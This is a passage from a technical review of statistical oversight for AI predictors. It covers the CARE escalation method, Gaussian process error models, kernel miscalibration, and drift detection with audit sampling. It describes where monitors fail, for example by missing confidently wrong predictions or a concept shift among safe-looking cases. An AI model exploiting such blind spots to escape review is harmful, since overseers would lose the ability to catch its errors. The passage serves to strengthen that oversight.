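The improvement was largest where the AI's error rate had been highest. Zhang and colleagues divided the driving scenarios into six regions, according to how close the low-compute simulation came to a collision and how far its predicted path was from the real one. On a separate set of 2,000 scenarios, the AI's error rate in the worst region was 37.7%. CARE's corrections reduced it to 13.6% before any review, and it fell to 3.0% once people had decided the half of the cases that CARE escalated. That region had only 53 scenarios, so the figures are rough, but the error rate in a neighbouring region with 293 scenarios fell from 36.9% to 15.1%.

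The corrections made no difference in the region where the AI's error rate was already lowest, at 6.1%. CARE escalated only 10% of cases there, and the final error rate was 4.5%, the highest of the six regions. Calibrated escalation met the target overall but exceeded 5% in this region and one other, probably because it used most of its reviews on cases that looked dangerous and left confident mistakes uncorrected elsewhere. CARE stayed below 5% in all six regions, although its theorem doesn't guarantee this.

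### What the Gaussian process contributed

Unlike calibrated escalation, CARE uses a Gaussian process, reuses answers for calibration and keeps learning, so the comparisons above don't show which of these helped. Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of CARE with some parts replaced.

The most direct test of the Gaussian process replaces it with a linear corrector and keeps the rest of CARE. On the robot instructions, the linear version needed human answers for 57.9% of cases and the full version for 50.8%. The Gaussian process had learned faster. After 500 instructions, its recent escalation rate was 47.4% and its error rate before review was 21.4%, compared with 65.6% and 23.1% for the linear corrector. By the end of the stream, their error rates before review were nearly equal, at 18.7% for the Gaussian process and 18.5% for the linear corrector. On this dataset, linking similar cases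 therefore saved reviews early on but didn't make the final model more accurate.

The Gaussian process helped more when the AI's stated confidence was unreliable. For the workplace videos, Zhang and colleagues tried two confidence measures. One was the distance of the AI's hazard probability from 50%. The other came from asking the AI a follow-up question, and it was overconfident and worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. At a 2.5% target, switching to the follow-up measure raised the share of cases needing human answers by 28.0 percentage points for calibrated escalation and by 14.4 points for CARE with the linear corrector, but lowered it by 0.7 points for the full version of CARE. A Gaussian process with ordinary calibration and no continued learning was just as stable, with a fall of 1.2 points, so the stability seems to come from the Gaussian process. This simpler combination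 also stayed below 5% in all six driving regions.

Splitting the labelled answers between learning and calibration can cancel the benefit of learning. On the robot instructions, the linear corrector with separate calibration data needed human answers for 95.3% of cases, more than the 90.5% for calibrated escalation with no learning. Static CARE needed 60.3%, but it changes both the corrector and how the data are used, so the improvement can't be credited to either change alone. On the driving data, switching from the linear corrector to static CARE left the review rate almost unchanged (45.3% and 45.8%) but lowered the error rate from 3.63% to 2.48%.

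Continued learning accounts for much of the remaining gain. Over the last 1,000 driving scenarios, static CARE escalated 32.0% of them and had an error rate of 11.1% before review, while the full version escalated 25.6% and had an error rate of 8.6%.

### Where the experiments depart from the theory

The theorem assumes that every case comes independently from the same distribution and that reviewers are always right. The driving trials met the first condition by shuffling their scenarios, which a real deployment can't do. If reviewers got 3% of the escalated driving cases wrong, the final error rate would rise from 4.36% to about 5.2%, above the target. Their wrong answers would also enter the record and the calibration, which could do further harm.

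The experiments used no human reviewers. The answers came from a simulator for driving and from existing benchmark labels for the other datasets. The results are good evidence that CARE can learn to predict labels from a fixed source with few examples, but they don't show how it would perform with reviewers who are tired or inconsistent, or who see the AI's answer first.

According to the paper's main text, the average error rate stayed below every tested target, but the appendix shows exceptions on HateBench. At a 5% target, the averages for the eight detectors ranged from 3.71% to 5.31%, and at a 1% target, the average with the Perspective detector was 1.02%. These excesses are small and could be due to chance, since each average covers only ten trials. The experiments also used approximate weights, computed by replaying only a sample of possible histories and cutting them short, so the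 theorem doesn't strictly apply to these results.

A more serious departure is that the experiments left out the theory's separate rule for selecting some cases at random for learning, in addition to those that fail the confidence check. Zhang and colleagues designed such a rule, but in the experiments CARE reviewed only cases where its confidence was too low. Confident cases therefore had no chance of review, and inverse weights can't correct for that. If the AI is confidently wrong about some kind of case and no similar case looks doubtful, the reviews won't reveal the error.

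Reviewing a random sample of the confident cases would close this gap and add little work for reviewers. On the driving data, reviewing 2% of the cases that CARE decided automatically would raise the share needing human answers from 26.6% to about 28%. However, random reviews would find rare problems slowly. A kind of case that makes up 1% of the stream appears about 100 times in 10,000 scenarios, and if CARE decides all of them automatically, reviewers would see about two.

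## When few errors have been labelled

Suppose people have checked 500 of a predictor's answers, and the predictor is wrong 2% of the time. They will have found about 10 errors. A type of case that makes up 1% of inputs will appear about five times among the checked answers. If the predictor gets 20% of cases of this type wrong, the chance that all five checked answers are right is $0.8^5$, or 33%. The error model would then have no data showing that the error rate on this type of case is ten times the average.

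When only a few cases have been checked, finding an error in a region doesn't show that the region is unusually error-prone. If a reviewer checks five cases in each of 100 equally sized regions, where one region has a 20% error rate and the rest have about 1.8%, each ordinary region has about a 9% chance of showing at least one error. On average, about nine ordinary regions will show an error and could be mistaken for the bad one. Checking 14 cases in the bad region would give a 95% chance of finding at least one error, but a reviewer sampling at random would need to check about 1,400 cases overall to get 14 from that region.

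As a predictor improves, its error model has fewer errors to learn from. If the error rate falls to 0.2%, 500 checked cases contain about one error, and it takes about 5,000 to collect ten. This is less of a problem for numerical predictions, because every checked case has a residual, even when the predictor was nearly right. Where the task allows it, asking reviewers how bad an answer was, and not only whether it was wrong, provides more information from the same number of reviews.

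### Distances in many dimensions

A Gaussian process can pool evidence from similar cases, but with many features few cases are similar. Take inputs with $d$ independent features, each following a standard normal distribution. Two cases differ in each feature by an average squared amount of 2, so their squared distance averages $2d$. For a squared exponential kernel with a signal variance of 1, the typical value is therefore about

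$$\exp\left(-\frac{2d}{2\ell^2}\right) = \exp\left(-\frac{d}{\ell^2}\right)$$

Keeping the length-scale at 1 makes this vanish as features are added. Setting $\ell^2=d$ holds it at 0.37, but then the values bunch together.

| Features | Typical kernel value with $\ell=1$ | Middle 95% of kernel values with $\ell^2=d$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.03 to 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.13 to 0.72 |
| 100 | under $10^{-43}$ | 0.27 to 0.48 |
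| 1,000 | effectively 0 | 0.34 to 0.40 |

With ten features and a length-scale of 1, even the closest of 500 records typically has a correlation of only about 0.1 with a new case. The posterior mean therefore stays near the prior mean, and the posterior variance near the signal variance, for almost any new case. With 1,000 features and the longer length-scale, every record has about the same influence on every new case, so the model predicts roughly the average recorded error for all new cases, with roughly the same variance. The model's ranking does not help a reviewer much in either situation.

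Most research on this problem comes from Bayesian optimisation, which uses a Gaussian process to search for the best input to a function that takes a lot of time or money to evaluate. Hvarfner, Hellsten and Nardi (2024), in *Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimensions*, spread points evenly over a cube with sides of length 1 and used a length-scale of 0.5. In 18 dimensions, they needed about 3,000 points before the kernel showed visible correlation between them. In 24 dimensions, 5,000 points weren't enough. They propose a prior that favours longer length-scales as the number of dimensions grows, which assumes that the function is smoother than a standard prior implies.

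*We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (2025) points out that length-scales that grow any faster than this leave a prior over constant functions. The paper tests linear kernels instead. In an error model, a linear kernel would assume that the error rises or falls in a straight line with each feature, so it couldn't represent an isolated pocket of failures.

*Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (Papenmeier, Poloczek and Nardi, 2025) traces many failures in high dimensions to the starting values for the fit. If the search begins with length-scales that are far too short, all the kernel values are close to zero. A small change to a length-scale then barely changes the marginal likelihood, so the optimiser has little gradient to follow. A bad start like this could explain why the plain Gaussian process failed on the CT scans with 384 features in RIO's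 tests. Papenmeier and colleagues found that maximum-likelihood length-scales were good enough for state-of-the-art optimisation. That is encouraging, but optimisation only needs the model to lead to a good input, which it can do even if its variances are badly wrong elsewhere.

Binois and Wycoff (2021), in *A survey on high-dimensional Gaussian process modeling with application to Bayesian optimization*, review remedies that add structure to the model. Each one buys evidence with an assumption:

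- **Selecting features** assumes that errors depend on only a few of them. If the analyst drops one that matters, its effect turns into noise.
- **Embedding the inputs in fewer dimensions** assumes that errors vary along a few combinations of features. Someone has to find those combinations, and the directions in which the inputs vary most needn't be the ones in which errors vary.
- **Additive kernels** assume that the error is a sum of functions of one or a few features each.

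The additive assumption can mislead overseers when errors depend on a combination of features. Suppose a predictor is always wrong for elderly patients admitted at weekends and always right otherwise, with half the patients elderly and, independently, half admitted at weekends. The best sum of an age effect and a weekend effect estimates an error rate of 75% for patients with both features, 25% for those with only one, and −25% for those with neither. The ranking is still right, but the half of patients with only one feature look moderately risky even though the predictor never errs on them.

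Giving each feature its own length-scale lets the fit weight the features itself, but ten errors are far too few to set 384 length-scales. An analyst with so few errors would probably do better to choose two or three features by hand, including the predictor's own output.

### Settings that fit the record but not the errors

Even with one feature, a small set of labelled errors can be too little to determine the kernel settings. In the example with residuals of 0.2 at $x=0$ and 1.0 at $x=1$, the best of three length-scales makes the data only about 1.2 times as probable as the worst, yet the three give very different predictions at $x=2$.

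| Length-scale | Posterior mean at $x=2$ | Posterior variance at $x=2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.19 |

The usual procedure picks one row and reports its variance as if the settings were known. If it picks the last row, a reviewer sees a low-variance estimate that depends on a nearly arbitrary choice of settings.

Fitting can also attribute all the structure in the data to noise and set the signal variance close to zero. The posterior variance of a squared exponential model can't exceed the signal variance, so it is also close to zero everywhere, even at inputs unlike any that have been labelled. The model then predicts the prior mean for every case, with apparent certainty. An analyst who relies on high variance as a warning can easily miss this failure.

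In *Robust Prediction Variance Estimation for Gaussian Process Regression Under Covariance Smoothness Misspecification*, Rivera (2026) measured how much a wrong kernel can matter. He generated functions on a square from four processes of increasing roughness, fitted a squared exponential kernel to 36, 49 or 100 noisy observations, and counted how often the 95% interval contained the true value. The table gives the percentages at a point near the centre of the square, with 100 observations on a regular grid and 1,000 repetitions.

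| True process | Standard interval | Bootstrap correction | Rivera's correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared exponential (the kernel is right) | 94 | 96 | 99 |
| Matérn, slightly rougher | 88 | 89 | 96 |
| Matérn, moderately rougher | 82 | 85 | 94 |
| Matérn, much rougher | 63 | 69 | 86 |

The fit treats the variation it can't follow as noise, as it does when the length-scale is too long. More observations didn't help. For the roughest process, coverage at this point was 62% with 36 observations, 69% with 49 and 63% with 100. According to Rivera's theory, this is because the error due to the wrong smoothness approaches a positive constant as observations fill the square, while the error due to estimating the settings shrinks in proportion to $1/n$.

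A bootstrap correction simulates new datasets from the fitted model, refits the settings to each, and adds the resulting uncertainty to the interval. This helps little here because the simulated data come from the same wrong kernel. Rivera's correction instead uses cross-validation to compare the squared errors on held-out points with the variances the model gave them. It smooths the ratio across neighbouring points and multiplies the variance by the smoothed ratio. The intervals also allow for heavier tails than a Gaussian's. Rivera's correction helps most when the kernel is badly wrong, though 86% is still well short of 95%. When the kernel is right, the corrected intervals are about 70% longer than necessary.

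These were fairly favourable conditions for an error model, with two input dimensions and a signal variance ten times the noise variance. In a record of a good predictor's mistakes, that ratio may be reversed.

Hadji and Szábo (2019), in *Can we trust Bayesian uncertainty quantification from Gaussian process priors*, study an idealised version of regression, using a close approximation to the squared exponential kernel with a length-scale chosen by marginal likelihood. They prove that, for a broad class of functions, the probability that the model's 95% region contains the true function tends to zero as the amount of data grows. The fitted length-scale is too long, which makes the curve too smooth and the region too narrow. For very smooth functions, the analyst can avoid this problem by widening the region by a constant factor.

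Their simulations drew 100 datasets from one function and checked nominal 95% intervals at three points. At one point, the intervals contained the true value in 92% to 98% of datasets, depending on the sample size. At the function's highest point, they contained it in 1% of datasets with 100 or 500 observations, and in none with 1,000. With yes-or-no labels, coverage at the peak was 29% with 100 observations and fell to 12% with 500. In an error model, the peak is where the predictor performs worst, so intervals that are reliable over most of the input space can still badly understate the error in the region a reviewer most needs to see. The function was chosen to illustrate the theorem, and coverage might be better at a peak of a different shape.

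Hadji and Szábo propose two repairs. The first widens every interval by a factor of $\log n$. This raised coverage at the peak to at least 96%, but with 100 numerical observations it made the intervals 4.6 times as wide. The second shortens the fitted length-scale by a factor of $\sqrt{\log n}$. It gave narrower intervals, and they present it as the better solution, but coverage at the peak was still only 35% to 55% with numerical observations and 36% to 45% with yes-or-no labels.

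No choice of intervals is likely to avoid this trade-off entirely. *On the Inference of Applying Gaussian Process Modeling to a Deterministic Function* (2020) proves that a misspecified model can't achieve both the best prediction and a strong form of interval reliability. The theory also leaves out much of ordinary practice. *Maximum likelihood estimation and uncertainty quantification for Gaussian process approximation* (2020) analyses fitting the signal variance to noiseless data, and its results don't extend to fitting several model settings at once.

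### Priors, averaging and fresh cases

A prior on the settings can rule out the worst fits. If the analyst expects errors to vary over a few years of age, a prior on that length-scale can prevent a fitted value of 0.01 or 1,000 years. A prior that keeps the signal variance away from zero prevents a fit that attributes everything to noise. With ten errors on record, such priors will strongly influence the result, so it is worth refitting with different priors to see whether the same cases rank highest.

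Averaging over the settings accounts for uncertainty about them, which picking one ignores. In the two-residual example, suppose the three length-scales are equally likely beforehand, and weight each by how well it explains the data. The variance at $x=2$ is the weighted average of the three variances plus the weighted variance of the three means. This comes to about 0.74, compared with 0.61 from the best setting alone. Averaging only covers the settings under consideration, so if the errors have a sharp edge and every candidate is a smooth curve, the average is smooth too. Hadji and Szabó prove good coverage for averaging over length-scales only after widening the credible region by a multiple of $\log n$.

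Using a rougher kernel is another precaution. In Hadji and Szábo's plots, a Matérn kernel followed the true function better than the squared exponential did, but they left the Matérn kernel out of the repeated trials because it took too long to compute.

Conformal checks don't depend on the kernel being right. *Conformalized Kernel Ridge Regression* (2016) found that a wrong kernel setting made the Gaussian process intervals unreliable but not the conformal ones, and *Conformal Approach To Gaussian Process Surrogate Evaluation With Coverage Guarantees* (2024) develops such a check for models of simulations that take a lot of computation. As with CARE, though, the guarantee holds only on average over all cases, not within each region.

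For oversight, the most useful test is whether the error model finds more mistakes than random selection would. If 500 fresh cases include 10 errors and the error model chooses 50 cases for review, it can be compared with a random choice of 50. The random choice would contain one error on average, three or more about 7% of the time, and four or more about 1% of the time. Catching three of the ten errors could therefore be luck, but catching five almost certainly isn't. This test still provides little information about particular regions, because a region with 1% of the inputs contributes only about five of the fresh cases.

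### Choosing the next case to label

When labels are scarce, it seems wasteful to label cases where the model's uncertainty is already low. *Variance-guided sampling* requests labels where the posterior variance is highest. *Can Learning Deteriorate Control?* (Dai, Lederer and colleagues, 2023) uses a version of this to control machines whose dynamics are partly unknown. The controller takes a new measurement when the Gaussian process's uncertainty is too high to guarantee that the machine will stay within a set distance of its intended path. The guarantee assumes that the unknown dynamics are a draw from a Gaussian process with the chosen kernel, and a small record of a predictor's errors can't establish that the same assumption holds for them.

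The highest variance can also belong to a case that will never recur. With fixed settings, a review at $x_*$ lowers the variance at $x$ by

$$\frac{c(x,x_*)^2}{v(x_*)+\sigma^2}$$

where $c$ is the posterior covariance, as in the formula for updating the mean. Compare an oddity with a variance of 1 and no neighbours with a group of 100 near-identical cases, each with a variance of 0.5. With a noise variance of 0.1, reviewing the oddity removes 0.91 of variance in total. Reviewing one member of the group removes about 0.42 from each of the 100. A rule that adds up the reduction over the cases likely to arrive would choose the group. The oddity may still deserve a review for its own sake, particularly if a mistake on it would be costly.

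*Active testing* aims instead to measure the predictor's average loss with as few labels as possible. It can use the same sampling rule and inverse weights as Zrnic and Candès. When answers are simply right or wrong, the rule is to sample in proportion to the square root of the error rate. If the analyst somehow knew the error rates in the opening example, 500 labels would include about 16 from the bad region instead of five, and the chance of seeing no error there would fall from 33% to 3%.

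But the analyst doesn't know the error rates and may guess them wrong. If the initial error model puts the bad region's error rate at 0.5%, the same rule checks only two or three cases there, and the chance of seeing no error rises above one half. Mixing in some random cases again reduces this risk, and it also provides data for comparing the targeted rule with random selection.

### Dividing labels between tasks

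Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, studied how much adaptive labelling saves when a budget has to cover many tasks. A firm might use a language model to predict the answers to dozens of survey questions and then pay people to answer some of them. The aim is to estimate the average human answer to every question. Each question $q$ has a *difficulty* $A_q$, the variance that remains in people's answers after making the best use of the model's prediction. With $n_q$ human answers, the estimate for that question has a variance of $A_q/n_q$. If $w_q$ is the question's importance and $c_q$ the cost of an answer, the best allocation is

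$$n_q \propto \sqrt{\frac{w_q A_q}{c_q}}$$

Suppose two equally important questions have difficulties of 4 and 1, and the budget is 30 answers. An equal split gives a total variance of 4/15 + 1/15, or about 0.33. The rule assigns 20 answers to the harder question and 10 to the easier one, which reduces the total variance to 4/20 + 1/10, or 0.30.

Nobody knows each question's difficulty in advance, so Ye and colleagues estimate it from the answers as they arrive. Their policy adds an allowance for uncertainty to each estimate, so that a few unrepresentative answers don't make it stop collecting answers to a question too early. In simulations with 100 questions, the policy matched the accuracy that equal allocation reached with 1,000 to 2,000 human answers, while using 17.9% to 22.7% fewer.

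The savings were much smaller on real data. Ye and colleagues took 68 questions from a survey of more than 2,000 people, along with predictions from GPT-4.1-mini, and simulated the labelling by resampling the recorded answers. The policy saved at most 4.5% compared with equal allocation. Below about 1,650 answers, or 24 per question, equal allocation was more accurate.

The loss at small budgets came mainly from the 25 questions with only two possible answers. If the first few people happen to agree, the estimated variance drops, the policy collects fewer answers, and the poor early estimate lasts longer. The same problem can arise when errors are rare, since five right answers in a row make a region look accurate, with little uncertainty left. In further tests, a larger allowance for uncertainty reduced the problem.

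The potential savings also depend on how much the tasks differ in difficulty. When Ye and colleagues rescaled the survey data to make the difficulties more alike, equal allocation was the most accurate practical method. When they made the differences much larger than in the real survey, the policy's error was 18.4% lower than equal allocation's.

None of this is direct evidence for a Gaussian process over inputs. The policy has no kernel and doesn't use answers to one question to estimate the difficulty of another. It starts with a list of known tasks, whereas an error model has to find the regions where a predictor fails. Within each question, it samples people at random rather than targeting those for whom the prediction is wrong. High difficulty doesn't necessarily mean that the AI did badly, because difficulty includes disagreement between people and inconsistency within one person. When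 the same people answered the questions twice, the average agreement between their earlier and later answers was 0.817 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.757 between the AI's predictions and their later answers.

A kernel across questions could let evidence from one question inform estimates for similar ones. This would help most at small budgets, where the policy did worst, but it could also spread a misleading early result. Testing this would require running the policy with and without the kernel on the same answers and comparing both with equal allocation.

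## When inputs or errors change after deployment

A record of checked cases reflects the inputs, right answers and predictor at the time of checking. Any of these can change later, but the error model still uses the old record. The main studies of the method offer little evidence about the effects of such changes. Claros Olivares assumes that cases have the same distribution in training, testing and deployment, and Zhang and colleagues drew all the cases in each test of CARE from one population.

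### Three changes in a heating network

*Learning, fast and slow* (Boca de Giuli, La Bella and Scattolini, 2025) uses a simulated district heating network that sends hot water from a central station to five users. Neural networks predict 17 temperatures and flows from the supply temperature and the users' heat demands, and Gaussian processes correct the networks' recent errors. In the first week of training data, each demand lies between 100 and 300 kW.

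A simpler error model shows what can go wrong in such a network. Its only feature is demand, with a length-scale of 50 kW, and the model has a signal variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.1. The record holds ten residuals for the return water temperature, all at a demand of 200 kW, and they average 0.5°C.

| What changes | Demand of the new case | True average residual | Posterior mean | Posterior variance |
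|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 200 kW | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Winter arrives | 400 kW | 2.0 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| A pipe loses its insulation | 200 kW | 2.0 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Engineers retrain the predictor | 200 kW | 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.01 |

Winter brings a *covariate shift*. The old residuals are still correct for the recorded demands, but none of those demands is close to 400 kW. The posterior mean there returns to its prior value of zero, which is badly wrong, but the high variance serves as a warning. The variance rises only if the error model's features reflect the shift. A model that received only the time of day would treat a January morning like an October one, and feature collapse can hide a shift in the same way. Boca de Giuli and colleagues give their Gaussian processes the networks' outputs and recent errors but not the demands, so they check the inputs separately.

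The damaged pipe is a *concept shift*, because the same demand now leads to a different temperature. The input is similar to earlier ones, so the variance stays at 0.01, although the true error is four times the estimate. Once the predictor is retrained, it no longer has an offset of 0.5°C, but the error model still corrects for one, which makes an accurate prediction worse.

Covariate shift changes which inputs arrive but not the systematic error $f$. Concept shift changes $f$ by changing the true values, and a predictor update changes it by changing the predictor's outputs. If the kernel settings and features are fixed, neither change to $f$ affects the posterior variance. An organisation usually knows when it has updated its predictor, but if it buys predictions from a supplier that updates without notice, the update may look exactly like a concept shift.

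### Gaussian process uncertainty under real shifts

*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) compared 12 ways of producing 95% intervals on seven datasets. Its Gaussian processes predict the quantity of interest rather than another predictor's errors, but the variance formula is the same.

One dataset comes from a low-cost air-quality sensor that stood beside an accurate analyser on an Italian road. The task was to estimate the carbon monoxide level from the sensor's readings, the temperature and the humidity. Lawal and colleagues trained on hourly data from before 1 December 2004 and tested on data from then until early April. Each feature was outside its earlier range in at most 1.6% of the test hours, but winter conditions and the sensor's ageing had changed how the readings related to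 the carbon monoxide level.

The intervals from the two Gaussian process methods contained the true level only 71% to 72% of the time. These were the worst results among the 11 methods that always gave an interval, and the best was 92%. In one run examined more closely, the Gaussian process's monthly coverage stayed between 69% and 74% from December to March. All four methods compared in that run had covered 93% to 97% of held-out hours from before December, so the problem was not visible in the earlier data.

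On five other datasets, all the test cases lay beyond the training range of one feature, so the variance should have risen. How much it rose depended on the kernel. For a ship's gas turbine at speeds above those in the training data, a squared exponential kernel gave intervals that contained every true value but were twice as wide as the target's range. For the heating load of buildings with more glazing than any in the training data, the same kernel's intervals contained 8% of the true values. When Lawal and colleagues used validation data to choose the kernel, coverage fell to 80% on the turbine and rose to 48% on the buildings.

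Very wide intervals would at least send the turbine cases to a person. The building result is more worrying for oversight because intervals that are far too narrow could let most of the wrong predictions pass without review. Validation on familiar data also could not identify the safer settings. Across the tuned methods, improvement on validation data had a correlation of 0.33 with improvement on ordinary test data, but only 0.04 with improvement under the severe shifts.

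Results on satellite images and galaxies also suggest that a Gaussian process only partly helps when inputs change. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that a Gaussian process output layer roughly halved satellite-image models' overconfidence under heavy cloud, with similar accuracy. Temperature scaling fitted to clean images left one group of models' calibration error almost unchanged, at 0.400 before and 0.403 after. None of the methods fully restored calibration. In *Scalable Logistic Gaussian Process Density Regression with Kinetic Langevin Sampling* (2026), the model's 90% intervals were accurate on galaxies similar to the training ones, but its performance fell further behind that of TabPFN-3.5 as the test galaxies became less similar.

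### Comparing new residuals with the predicted range

Once a true answer arrives, an analyst can measure how far the residual is from the error model's estimate, in standard deviations that include the noise. If nothing has changed and the model is sound, this distance should be less than 2 about 95% of the time. After the pipe damage, a residual of 2.0 is 4.5 standard deviations from the estimate, so one case is enough to raise suspicion.

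Smaller changes take longer to find. If the average residual rises from 0.5 to 0.8, a typical new residual is only 0.9 standard deviations from the estimate, while the average of 20 new residuals is 2.5 standard deviations away. Averaging reduces the noise but not the uncertainty about $f$ at 200 kW, which all 20 differences share. If the differences were independent, the average would be 4.1 standard deviations away.

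Penacho Riveiros and colleagues account for shared uncertainty by computing the covariance between every pair of new residuals. They use these covariances to rescale the residuals so that, if the system had not changed, the residuals would be independent with a variance of 1. The sum of their squares would then follow a chi-square distribution, which gives the probability that an unchanged system would produce a sum at least as large as the one observed. The user sets the alarm threshold by choosing an acceptable rate of false alarms. Because every test can raise a false alarm, weekly tests at a rate of 5% would produce two or three a year even if the system never changed.

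An alarm doesn't identify the cause, so Boca de Giuli and colleagues use two checks in order:

1. They compare the networks' recent errors with errors on reference data, using a distance that allows for the spread of each output and the correlations between outputs. If the errors look normal, they do nothing, however unusual the inputs are.
2. If the errors look abnormal, they compare the recent inputs with the training inputs of each network. When the inputs match none of them, they train an additional network for the new conditions. When the inputs do match, they conclude that the plant itself has changed, discard all the networks and start again.

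Checking errors first is sensible because a predictor can be accurate on unfamiliar inputs, as it was for the notchback cars. The alarm limit needs more care. Boca de Giuli and colleagues set it so that 99.73% of reference distances fall within it, and they accept a new batch only if at least 99.73% of its distances do too. A week of readings at five-minute intervals gives 2,016 distances. In an unchanged plant, an average of about 5.4 of these would exceed the limit, but the rule allows only five. If the readings were independent, nearly half of the weekly batches from an unchanged plant would cause a false alarm.

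The heating network's sensors supply true values within minutes, but when people supply them, they may take weeks or never arrive. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that practitioners then monitor changes in the inputs, although these correlate only weakly with losses in performance. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) similarly criticises shift detectors that ignore how much a shift affects performance. Monitoring the posterior variance has the same weakness.

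### Auditing cases that look safe

Under selective feedback, most new residuals come from cases that already looked risky. A concept shift among safe-looking cases can therefore go unnoticed unless people also review some of them at random.

Suppose a predictor gets 2% of its automatic decisions wrong and reviewers audit 50 of these decisions each month. If the organisation investigates whenever an audit finds four or more mistakes, it will investigate without cause in about 2% of months. If the error rate jumps to 10%, the first audit after the jump has about a 75% chance of finding at least four mistakes.

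The audit is much less likely to detect a change that affects few cases. If the predictor starts to fail on every case of a type that makes up 1% of its decisions, about 60% of monthly audits won't include any of those cases, and an audit that does may still find fewer than four mistakes. An organisation that can name the types of case it worries about can sample them more heavily and record each case's chance of selection. It can't do this for types it hasn't thought of, so some of the sample should remain purely random.

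### Refitting after a predictor update

A predictor update is the easiest change to repair, because the true answers haven't changed. If the organisation has stored them, it can run the new predictor on the old inputs and compute new residuals without paying for any reviews:

$$r_i^{\text{new}} = y_i - h_{\text{new}}(x_i)$$

It also has to recompute any features taken from the predictor, refit the kernel settings and reset the escalation threshold. In the heating example, the ten residuals change from about 0.5 to about zero, and the unwanted correction disappears. When Boca de Giuli and colleagues add a network, they similarly recompute the reference errors for the new combination.

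This works only if reviewers recorded the right answer. If they recorded only that a ten-class classifier was wrong, and the new classifier gives a different answer, nobody can tell from the record whether the new answer is right. Most written answers present the same problem, because a reviewer's verdict on one text doesn't show whether a different text is good.

A new predictor may also have trained on the reviewed cases, and its errors on them would then understate its errors elsewhere. Keeping random cases out of training may not be enough when several cases come from one source. Lawal and colleagues show this with sensor readings from jet engines. Coverage on new engines was 2 to 6 percentage points lower when they calibrated intervals on held-out readings from engines the model had trained on than when they held out whole engines. The difference could reach 12 points near the end of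 an engine's life. A hospital that updates a predictor should likewise hold out all of a patient's scans, or all the scans from one site if it plans to use the predictor at new sites.

Instead of retraining a predictor when conditions change, one can keep it and use fresh labels to learn where it now fails. Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026) do this in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*. Their *audit model*, an ordinary classifier rather than a Gaussian process, estimates the probability that the old predictor is right. They use this estimate to build conformal prediction sets.

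In one test, the old predictor had been trained to recognise tumours in tissue images from one hospital. In the new population, 90% of images came from that hospital and 10% from another, with different patients, staining and imaging. Zhou and colleagues used between 200 and 2,000 fresh labels, split between training the audit model and calibrating prediction sets to contain the right answer 90% of the time. Every method reached 90% coverage overall, but standard conformal sets left out the right answer too often on images where the old predictor was unreliable. The audit model improved coverage on those images with sets of about the same average size. Retraining the predictor on the same labels gave larger sets that did little to separate reliable from unreliable images.

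This is good evidence that an error model can make better use of a few hundred labels than full retraining can. But the fresh labels came from the same mixture of hospitals as the test images, so the results don't show how the old predictor would perform after a shift but before new labels arrive. Zhou and colleagues also acknowledge that a good audit model is hard to train with very little data.

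### Letting old reviews fade

An error model can allow for gradual change by comparing the dates of two cases as well as their features:

$$k\big((x,t),(x',t')\big) = k(x,x')\,\exp\left(-\frac{|t-t'|}{\tau}\right)$$

With a decay time $\tau$ of 30 days, a 60-day-old review keeps $e^{-2}$, or about 14%, of its covariance with a new case that has the same features. The table shows the effect when the record contains one residual of 1.0, the signal variance is 1, and the noise variance is 0.1.

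| Age of the review in days | Covariance kept | Posterior mean for the same input | Posterior variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 7 | 79% | 0.72 | 0.43 |
| 30 | 37% | 0.33 | 0.88 |
| 60 | 14% | 0.12 | 0.98 |

The variance now rises for familiar inputs that nobody has checked recently, so a rule that escalates high-variance cases will send some of them for review. The posterior mean for these inputs also moves back toward the prior mean, which is another reason not to set the prior mean to zero when the recorded values are losses.

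An equivalent method updates the model at each time step. *Sequential Inference for Gaussian Processes* (2026) describes *back-to-prior forgetting*, which Van Vaerenbergh and colleagues introduced in 2012. With a forgetting factor $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, a posterior mean $\mu$ and variance $v$ become

$$\mu \leftarrow \sqrt{\lambda}\,\mu, \qquad v \leftarrow \lambda v + (1-\lambda)s^2$$

where $s^2$ is the signal variance and the prior mean is zero. A daily factor of 0.936 reproduces the table. *Robust, Online, and Adaptive Decentralized Gaussian Processes* (2025) points out the correspondence between this method and the exponential kernel, and reports that putting time in the kernel was simpler and more effective in practice.

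Steady forgetting discards useful reviews if the errors haven't changed. With the kernel above, even a thousand 60-day-old reviews of an input can't bring the variance of its current error below 0.98, because errors 60 days apart are only weakly correlated under that kernel. One remedy is to apply the decay to only half of the signal variance. A 60-day-old review then keeps 57% of its covariance with the current error, and many such reviews can lower the variance to about 0.68.

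Steady forgetting also reacts too slowly to sudden changes. If a pipe fails overnight, yesterday's reviews still keep 97% of their covariance. Discarding the old record after an alarm is quicker but leaves the model with little evidence. *DAO-GP Drift Aware Online Non-Linear Regression Gaussian-Process* (2025) combines decay with a change detector and adapts according to how severe the change is. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics* (2026) instead empties the record at fixed intervals or keeps only a recent window. It shows that drift within the remaining data adds a bias that the usual Gaussian process error bound omits. A short window reduces this bias but increases the variance because it contains fewer cases.

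The decay time is hard to estimate. An analyst can fit it along with the length-scale by marginal likelihood, but a record of one winter contains only one change from autumn to winter.

### Reweighting old cases

Under covariate shift, the old residuals are still valid, but their average no longer describes the cases that now arrive. *Importance weighting* corrects the average by giving each old case the weight

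$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}$$

which is the ratio of its input's frequency now to its frequency in the old record. Suppose cold days made up 20% of the record and now make up 60% of cases. Each cold day gets a weight of 3 and each mild day 0.5. If the average loss is 4 on cold days and 1 on mild days, the overall average rises from 1.6 to 2.8.

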